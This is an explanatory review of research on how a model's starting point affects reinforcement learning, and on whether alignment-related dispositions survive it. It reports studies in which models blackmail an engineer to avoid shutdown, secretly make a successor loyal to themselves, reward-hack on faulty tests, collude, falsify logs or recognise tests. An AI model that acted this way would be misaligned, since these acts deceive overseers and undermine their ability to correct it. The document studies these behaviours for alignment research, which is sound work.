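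With 10,000 varied prompts, the starting model affected how soon OLMo 3 deteriorated. Clay and colleagues trained three versions, taken after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning. Entropy rose in all three, but later in the versions with more tuning. In the supervised fine-tuned version, entropy rose sharply at around step 400, when test scores also collapsed.

The narrow and broad sets differed in size as well as subject, and training on only 100 questions repeats each one many more times. For Qwen, subject seems to matter more than size, because Shao and colleagues got a similar gain from a much larger set of mathematics questions.

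### Families under a correct reward

Random rewards make it unusually easy for the starting model to determine the trained model's behaviour, because they don't favour any other behaviour. Comparing families under a correct reward is a fairer test of the view that optimisation pressure dominates.

Some of the evidence favours the view that optimisation pressure dominates. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers, although its answers were correct 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Rewarding correct answers made it use code less, and had the same effect on the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model, which was also less accurate with code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was more accurate with code, first used more of it, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The same reward thus moved three models with different habits in broadly the same direction. But models that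 had never written code did not start writing it, so the reward changed how often models used the styles they already had without giving them new ones.

Wu and colleagues tested each trained model on their new arithmetic problems and compared it with the best of 16 attempts by the same model before this training. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed that level, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

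Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar gap with smaller models. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, Qwen improved far more. They attribute this to four habits that Qwen already had and Llama lacked: checking its work, backtracking after a failed attempt, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Checking and backtracking mattered most. Training can't reinforce successful checking if the model never checks its work.

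Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, extended the comparison to ten base models, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and several sizes of Qwen. The models followed distinct patterns during training. The team warn that Qwen2.5 may be unrepresentative, since its base models already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers. But they also saw small models from outside the Qwen family start to reconsider their own reasoning, which researchers call an "aha moment".

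Llama and Qwen earned different amounts of reward on Countdown, so the objection that the weaker model had not finished learning applies here too.

### What differs between families

Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ in pretraining text, size, later tuning and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). When they respond differently to the same reward and the rest of the set-up is the same, the starting model must matter, but the comparison can't show which difference between the models was responsible. Shao and colleagues suspect the pretraining data, which is plausible, but they did not vary the data while keeping everything else fixed.

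The rest of the set-up is also hard to keep the same across families. Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models their official system prompt and gave the other models no system prompt. Even identical settings can favour one family if researchers originally chose those settings because they worked well on that family. Shared settings may favour Qwen in this way, because much of the research on RLVR has used it.

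Shao and colleagues tested ten models, but their experiment is closer to a comparison of three families than to ten independent tests. Models from one family tend to respond alike, probably because they share pretraining data.

Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences. Under random rewards, Llama models generally got worse in Shao and colleagues' runs, but Chen and colleagues used a version that had learned from a stronger model's answers, and it got better. Supervised fine-tuning took OLMo2-7B from never writing code to writing it in 98% of answers. Tuning after pretraining can therefore change both a model's habits and its response to a reward, so a family's name only roughly describes a model's starting point. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama extra training on text that contained the habits it lacked, after which it improved about as much as Qwen.

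## Changing what a model starts with, on purpose

Changing a single known thing about one model, then training every version with the same reward, is a stronger design than comparing model families. Gandhi and colleagues did this when they gave Llama extra training. Other researchers have set the starting probability of one behaviour directly, or pretrained models from scratch on text they chose.

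### Teaching a model one phrase

Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a misspelt version of the "box of chocolates" line from *Forrest Gump*. The reward was zero without the exact line and between 0.5 and 1 with it, depending on how much extra text the model wrote. They used three versions of each of four Qwen models. One was unedited. They fine-tuned another on film quotations, with the target line making up a fifth of the examples, to make the line more likely. They fine-tuned the third to predict the line as badly as possible, which reduced the line's probability to about zero.

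The table shows how often each version produced the line before and after reinforcement learning, in 10,000 sampled answers.

| Model | Line made more likely | Unedited | Line suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

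Two versions of Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and 29%, and both ended above 99%. The starting difference disappeared, as optimisation dominance predicts. But the same reward had no effect on the five versions that started at zero, including the unedited version of the largest model.

When a model is unlikely to produce a line at the start, training seldom has an example of it to strengthen. With eight answers per group, a line with a 3.5% chance of appearing in each answer turns up in about a quarter of the groups, and a line with a 0.5% chance in about 4%. Even the unedited Qwen2-7B made little progress for its first 40 or so steps.

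Someone who thinks optimisation pressure dominates could argue that Qwen3-1.7B only needed more time. That is plausible, because a rare behaviour grows slowly at first. It is less plausible for the versions that showed the behaviour in none of 10,000 samples, although that result is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.03%.

### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to the rewarded behaviour, with a coefficient:

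$$C = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π_ref the starting model and π\* the best policy for the training objective. The coefficient C is the largest factor by which training would have to multiply any answer's probability to reach π\*, so a high C means poor coverage. It is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a high-scoring one. If the best policy always produces the film line, C is about 28 for the unedited Qwen2-7B, about 208 for Qwen3-1.7B, and infinite for a model that can never produce the line.

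Foster and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, any algorithm must draw at least about

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples to get close to the best policy. R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty makes the task easier because it keeps the best policy near the starting model.

This limit applies to computing time. Even when coverage is poor, a well-designed algorithm can learn from few reward scores, but it still has to generate a great many answers to find the ones worth scoring.

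Coverage of complete answers can be much worse than coverage of the steps that make them up. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole solution about once in 3,000 attempts. If the reward gives credit for individual steps, training can strengthen the correct ones long before the first complete solution appears.

### Rewarding partial progress

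Clay and colleagues tested this on one problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y, each between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first bracket is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

One reward gave credit only for the answer 117. The other gave 1 for 117 and up to 0.6 for five steps towards it, with later steps worth more. It also gave 0.6 for the answer 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract the shared pair. A second language model judged the steps. The team again used three versions of a model, this time Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and sampled 128 answers to measure each result.

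| Share of answers that were correct | Solution made more likely | Unedited | Solution suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After the pass-or-fail reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After the reward for partial steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The first two versions ended 76 points apart under the pass-or-fail reward, but under the reward for partial steps the gap was small enough that sampling error could explain it. The effect of the starting model can therefore depend on how the reward is written, even when two rewards have the same best answer.

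Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never produces. Their results support a weaker claim, because the unedited model already solved the problem 3.9% of the time, and Qwen2-7B learned the film line from a slightly lower starting rate with a pass-or-fail reward.

They also tried a more detailed reward for the film line, based on how many single-character edits separated the model's text from the target. With it, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7% and the unedited Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. This reward also barely favoured an exact match over a near miss, since one wrong letter in 68 characters lowers the reward by only about 1.5%.

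The maths result is also limited because the team wrote the reward from a known solution and tested the model on the same problem. Developers can't write such a reward for a problem that nobody has solved. The model did combine steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used in fine-tuning, which suggests it had learned more than the number 117.

The suppressed version shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Under the reward for partial steps, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, although it never gave the right answer. Since 0.6 is the most a wrong answer can earn, the model had probably learned to do nearly everything except write 117. The edit seems to have trained it to avoid that answer without removing its ability to reach it.

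### Choosing the pretraining text

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled the starting model by pretraining small models from scratch on public mathematical text mixed with sets of worked problems in recognisable formats. Two sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, give solutions in different styles of code, and a third, OpenMathInstruct2, gives them in ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school-level word problems and counted how many answers followed each format.

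Usually, one format became dominant during a run. A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three sets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's code within one pass through the training questions. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same mixture, switched to ordinary language instead. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model had used ordinary language least often and had been more accurate when it used TinyGSM's code.

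So neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy can explain why the larger model came to answer in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger network is better at answering correctly in that format. If so, its accuracy there may have risen during training until ordinary-language answers earned more reward. This would also explain why a model's initial success rates can be a poor guide to how training will shift its behaviour.

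The most informative comparison is between two 150-million-parameter models pretrained on different amounts of OpenMathInstruct1. The model pretrained on four copies of that dataset initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of answers and the TinyGSM format in 28%. Reinforcement learning then made the TinyGSM format dominant. The model pretrained on eight copies started with similar shares, and the TinyGSM format was more accurate in both models, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and the model ended with lower accuracy.

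Zhao and colleagues treat this as a failure of reinforcement learning, and in most of their runs the more accurate format prevailed. This case is still some evidence against optimisation dominance, because the result reversed after a change in the pretraining text, even though the reward was the same and the better format was common from the start. The comparison involves only one pair of models, so chance may have contributed.

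### Chess

In chess, researchers can list every legal move and use a strong chess program to check which is best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving. They then rewarded the models for solving puzzles, with no reward if any move was wrong.

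Shen and colleagues compared models across 36 combinations of size and amount of pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next move in human games, scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher scores rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning. It should have fallen if further training were erasing the starting differences.

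That comparison mixes networks of different sizes, but ten of the runs used the same 20-million-parameter network with different amounts of pretraining. Curves fitted to those runs levelled off at estimated success rates between 12% and 47%, with higher ceilings for models with lower pretraining loss. These ceilings are extrapolations, but if they are right, more reinforcement learning would not have closed the gap. The team saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, where checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it.

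The starting model therefore strongly influenced how well the chess models played, but reinforcement learning could still change which move they preferred. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. The test positions did not appear in training, so that error may have carried over from positions where similar moves were good.

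Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had simply exaggerated the existing preferences. If so, raising every starting probability to the same power and rescaling would predict the trained policy. For example, squaring probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gives about 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling. The best-fitting power was 1.35, and it accounted for only about 17% of the change in the policy.

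Reinforcement learning therefore reordered the moves as well as making the model more decisive. This does not show that it produced moves the model would never have tried before, since a move with a 5% chance turns up at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time.

### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. The second view is that it "sharpens" the starting model. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

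$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 99.9%. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 is now 54%, but its pass@128 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is much more useful if it gets one attempt, although it can solve fewer of the problems.

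Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

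Some later results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model solved after training, but for which its most likely answer before training was wrong. It reports that the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training improved factual recall most when models had few attempts, and that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

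One objection to this evidence is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore warns against treating a high pass@k as proof that a model can reason its way to the answer. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the starting model solved, it had produced at least one sound solution to 24. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing may inflate some scores, but it probably doesn't explain the overall result.

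A deeper problem is that there is no natural limit to what a model "could already do", since even random text would include a correct proof given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use at most about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number. Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning adds nothing new therefore needs to specify a number of attempts.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that the order of training causes the sharpening. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school-level problems from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but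 slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned copy had already seen solutions to the same questions, so it had less left to discover during reinforcement learning.

These results show that narrowing is not inevitable, but 32 attempts are too few to rule out what Yue and colleagues found at 128 or 256 attempts. Some early copies improved with one random seed but not with another, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains on those problems much more than quadrupling the model's size.

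*KARL* (2026) describes models trained to search for information over many steps, and reports an improvement at every number of attempts (k) it measured. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in 16. This is good evidence of a large practical gain, but 16 attempts are again too few to reveal much about very rare successes.

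*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates solving a problem from finishing within the allowed length. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finished eight attempts at the problem and got them all wrong, and it finds that such gains are rare. This finding is more persuasive because the test can count an ability the model already had as new knowledge: a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 66% of the time.

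In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing coverage. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher introduced the new solutions, the gain supports the view that coverage was the obstacle, but it does not show that reinforcement learning could have found those solutions alone.

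As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated. The evidence seems to favour a limited version of the sharpening view, in which most of the measured gain from training with pass-or-fail rewards and ordinary sampling comes from making rare successes common. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods, and more detailed rewards can clearly extend what training achieves.

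### What training finds and what it favours

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened existing behaviours, the starting model would not necessarily determine the trained model's behaviour. The starting model can limit which behaviours training finds without determining which of them training strengthens. In the chess experiment, a move could start far down the list and end at the top. In *Echo Chamber*, a format used in 28% of answers displaced one used in 62%. Predictions based only on what each model did most often at the start would have been wrong in both cases.

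This separation is only partial. When two behaviours earn the same reward, the starting model can determine which one training produces, as the mathematics of reward-equivalent policies showed. The run with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 suggests that this can sometimes happen even when one behaviour earns more. To forecast a trained model's behaviour, we therefore need to estimate which behaviours the model will produce during training, how much reward each will earn, and how that reward will change as the model learns.

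The film-line experiment also shows that an unwanted behaviour's being rare before training is weak protection on its own. Qwen2-7B produced the line in fewer than one answer in 25 before training and in almost every answer afterwards. Even if a bad habit appears only occasionally in the starting model, a developer still has to ask whether the reward will favour it.

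## Whether dispositions learned earlier survive reinforcement learning

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty or a willingness to cause harm. Much reinforcement learning, such as training on maths answers, does not score dispositions. To find out what happens to them, researchers give copies of a model different dispositions, then train every copy in the same way.

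The simplest mathematical models predict that the differences will last, and Barzdukas and colleagues proved that they grow under one kind of update. Results from experiments on language models are more mixed.

### Pretraining on documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text describes AI systems. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second and third were trained on the same text plus AI-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in the second model's documents and badly in the third's. The fourth model was trained on text with most discussion of AI removed.

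The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts, but none of the 1,503 drawn from a textbook.

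On the article scenarios, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model with little text about AI, 51% for the one with bad examples and 9% for the one with good examples. Good examples also lowered the rate on the textbook scenarios, from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended beyond the situations the documents described.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference tuning, on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 13% of the time. The gap had shrunk from about 36 percentage points to 22.

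One result doesn't fit simple persistence: the model trained on bad examples ended with 27% misaligned choices, fewer than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse than the ordinary one. The table shows misaligned choices on the article scenarios before and after the later training.

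| When the team added the documents | Good examples | Bad examples | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% → 13% | 51% → 27% | 42 → 14 |
| Midtraining only | 6% → 24% | 67% → 45% | 61 → 20 |
| After midtraining | 1% → 15% | 74% → 46% | 73 → 31 |

Between a third and two-fifths of each gap survived, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.33 to 0.42 in the regression suggested earlier for applying Orzack and Sober's test to trained models. A β of 0 would mean that none of the starting difference remained. These figures are approximate because the prompt wording changed between the two measurements and the team trained only one model per condition.

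The later training also put fairly little pressure on these traits. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic requests, whereas the scenarios mostly test for traits such as deception and power-seeking. Developers can also reach a low rate of misaligned actions without these documents, as the Allen Institute did with its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which chose the misaligned action 15% of the time.

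### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI trained a more capable model on some of the same documents, then applied reinforcement learning. They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this step.

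All three copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it would not mask or exaggerate the effect of the documents. The models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so ability can't explain differences in their behaviour.

On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the model with good examples scored best and the model with bad examples scored worst, as expected. All three models scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller again on the textbook scenarios. During reinforcement learning, scores stayed level or fell slightly for the model with good examples and the one with no documents. Scores for the model with bad examples rose and then fell.

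The team also ran seven chat tests. These included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to blackmail someone when threatened with replacement. On five of the seven, good and bad examples led to similar scores. Good examples led to a better score on the blackmail test, and bad examples led to a better score on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. More reinforcement learning improved every chat score except blackmail.

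The last group of tests was agentic: the models took actions instead of just answering. Some tests measured whether they would secretly break rules, and others whether they would cheat on impossible coding tasks. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model with good examples did best on tests of colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of verifying a long document.

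Oddly, bad examples sometimes led to better behaviour than good ones, and on the chat tests both did at least as well as no documents. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation, but suggest that either kind of document might make misbehaviour more salient to the model, so that it picks up desirable tendencies more easily during reinforcement learning. Surprisingly, chat behaviour also improved when no reward scored it. Better reasoning may help a model work out what its developers would want, but the experiment did not test this.

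The team call these results preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Adding the documents earlier in pretraining might have had a more lasting effect. The documents could also have made the models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved. They ran each condition only once, so some of the odd reversals may be due to chance.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

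| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Added documents | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and preference tuning, with some safety data | Fine-tuning and RLVR, with no safety data |
| Tests | Two-option scenarios close to the documents | The same scenarios, plus chat and agentic tests |

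On the one test the studies share, both found a difference between good and bad examples that outlasted the later training, even though their headline results sound opposed. They disagree about how much of the difference remained, and several things could explain that. The amount of text is probably not the main one, since OpenAI's 340 million tokens is not far below the 500 million that Tice and colleagues used in their midtraining-only runs. But those 340 million tokens were probably a much smaller share of everything OpenAI's model had trained on.

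The chat and agentic results are harder to interpret. The documents may have given the model a broad disposition that reinforcement learning then erased, which would support the view that optimisation pressure overrides earlier training, even for traits that the reward ignores. Or the documents may have changed only how the model answered questions like those in the documents, in which case reinforcement learning had no broad disposition to erase.

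The evidence favours narrow learning over erasure, because the clear difference on scenarios close to the documents survived reinforcement learning. Other results from Tice and colleagues also suggest that such documents have narrow effects. Fiction about admirable AIs lowered misalignment much less than documents written around the test scenarios did, and even the effective documents barely changed the models' scores on a standard test of five broad personality traits.

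Chat and agentic test results from before reinforcement learning began would settle whether training erased a difference among the three OpenAI models. A difference that was present then and disappeared during training would be evidence of erasure.

### A reward for good behaviour

Training on documents can affect a model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the ones the documents describe. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail. This is evidence against treating narrow learning as a general rule, and the choice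 of documents seems to matter a lot.

The team then tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- one with only generic fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as maths and coding;
- one with the constitutional documents and the same fine-tuning;
- one with the documents and high-quality examples of harmless behaviour;
- one with the documents and high-quality answers to questions about its values.

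All four versions went through reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. This was true of admirable behaviour as well as the absence of bad behaviour.

The reward for harmlessness did not make the four versions converge in this run, as it should have if optimisation dominated. But the reward may have put little pressure on the behaviour in question. In a similar run that Anthropic describes, training focused on alignment lowered the rate of blackmail and related behaviour only slightly before levelling off. At the time, most of this training used ordinary chats, which look very different from a scenario where the model controls a company's email.

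The experiment also provides little evidence about rewards that are unrelated to the disposition or work against it, because its reward encouraged the same disposition as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, makes the same point and adds that Anthropic did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

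### Two motives with the same reward

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a task in which two motives could earn the same reward. The model assigns trading crews to jobs in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work don't mention cost. They midtrained copies of a model on documents describing one motive or the other. They then trained the copies only on cases where both motives lead to the same choice of crew, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

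With supervised fine-tuning, the documents determined how the models behaved. After 8,192 ambiguous examples, a 110-billion-parameter model with charter documents followed the charter in 90% of conflicts, and one with profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 92%.

When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive, the first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an evaluator who only talked to it would have missed the change.

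Baines and colleagues then replaced the supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents had given this model a 34% uplift in following the charter, compared with a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the uplift was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model often cited the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

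The models started with different dispositions and became alike, which seems to fit optimisation dominance. But the reward can't explain why they settled on the cheapest crew, because following the charter would have earned just as much in training. They may have favoured the cheapest crew because they were built on the same publicly released model, which already had some preference for low prices. Comparing prices is also an easier rule to learn than a charter with several clauses.

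Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They made the Gemma models by calculating how midtraining had changed the base model's weights and adding that change to the finished public model, so their results may not carry over to a normal sequence of training stages.

### Rewarding cheating or harm

A harder test is to reward bad behaviour and see whether earlier training limits the damage. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks (reward hacking) can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers can often prevent this spread by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny (2026) asked in *Shallow Beliefs* whether documents supplied beforehand could also prevent it.

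Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. By the end, models cheated almost 100% of the time whether or not they had been trained on the documents.

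Elsewhere, the runs with documents behaved worse than those without, which was not what the researchers had hoped. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four runs with documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of the four highest scores all coming from the runs with documents. The documents raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement learning, mainly on one test, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

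This is good evidence that optimisation pressure does not dominate behaviour outside the training tasks. The reward produced the same cheating in both groups, but their other behaviour depended on their earlier training. The result is also a warning to developers, because the documents changed the model's statements about reward hacking as intended but shifted its later behaviour in the opposite direction.

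Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. To check that documents could affect later behaviour, they wrote another set linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. The original model had no such link. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often, while neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and two sets of documents, which differed in other ways besides whether the link was new.

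O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, got a more encouraging result by inventing a word with no previous associations. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a context marked by this word. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving dangerous advice in that context.

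Without this preparation, the model's misalignment rose almost to the maximum, including on unrelated questions. When the documents covered several kinds of bad behaviour, misalignment stayed near the minimum outside the special context in every run. Documents covering only one kind slowed the spread but did not reliably stop it, and documents about harmless habits, such as relating everything to baking, did not work. Depending on the starting model, rewarding harm can therefore have its full effect where the reward applies and little effect elsewhere.

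This protection was fragile. In experiments that used supervised fine-tuning, the same method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Increasing the special documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the method less effective. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method does not outperform ordinary inoculation prompting, which is much simpler.

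### Experiments that could settle the question

Geodesic Research is giving large models different kinds of alignment training, then putting them through agentic reinforcement learning similar to what leading developers use. This would fill the largest gap in the evidence, because no published test combines a realistic reward with a detailed public description of the starting model.

A smaller experiment would give a clearer answer about traits that the reward ignores. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* proposes fine-tuning a model to have an irrelevant habit, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning. The experimenter would vary how often the habit appears at the start, apply the same reinforcement learning to each version, and use the results to estimate β. In a variant, the habit would appear only on tasks outside the reinforcement learning,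 which is closer to asking whether training on maths and coding changes a model's honesty.

An experimenter could investigate why Tice and colleagues' results differ from OpenAI's by training several copies of one model on the same documents, then using preference tuning on some and RLVR on others. The experimenter would run the nearby and distant tests on each copy before, during and after this later training. If differences on the distant tests disappeared only under RLVR, reinforcement learning would be responsible. If they disappeared equally under both methods, almost any long stretch of later training might have the same effect. If they were already absent before the later training, the documents would be responsible.

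## Repeating runs to separate reward, starting point and chance

Many of the experiments on dispositions trained only one model per condition, so a difference between two models could have come from their earlier training or from chance. Biologists have the same problem when two populations evolve differently. *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski, 1995) separated the two causes by repeating evolution several times from each of several starting points.

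The study used *E. coli* from a long-running experiment in which 12 populations, all descended from one ancestor, had lived on glucose for 2,000 generations. The team took one genotype from each population and founded three new populations with it, making 36. These lived for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The 12 founding genotypes had all adapted to glucose but differed in how well they grew on maltose.

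In this design, the change in the average across all 36 populations measures adaptation. The difference between groups with different founders measures history, and the difference between populations with the same founder measures chance, because those populations could diverge only through random events such as mutation and drift.

The populations ended with similar fitness on maltose, whichever founder they came from. History and chance more strongly affected cell size, which is only weakly correlated with fitness. A second experiment in the same paper produced the same contrast. If the team had measured only fitness, they would have missed most of the lasting effects of history.

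Fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes, so populations can reach similar fitness in different ways. For this reason, The LTEE, the website of the long-term experiment, suggests that similar fitness is perhaps not too surprising. A model's test score also combines the effects of many underlying changes.

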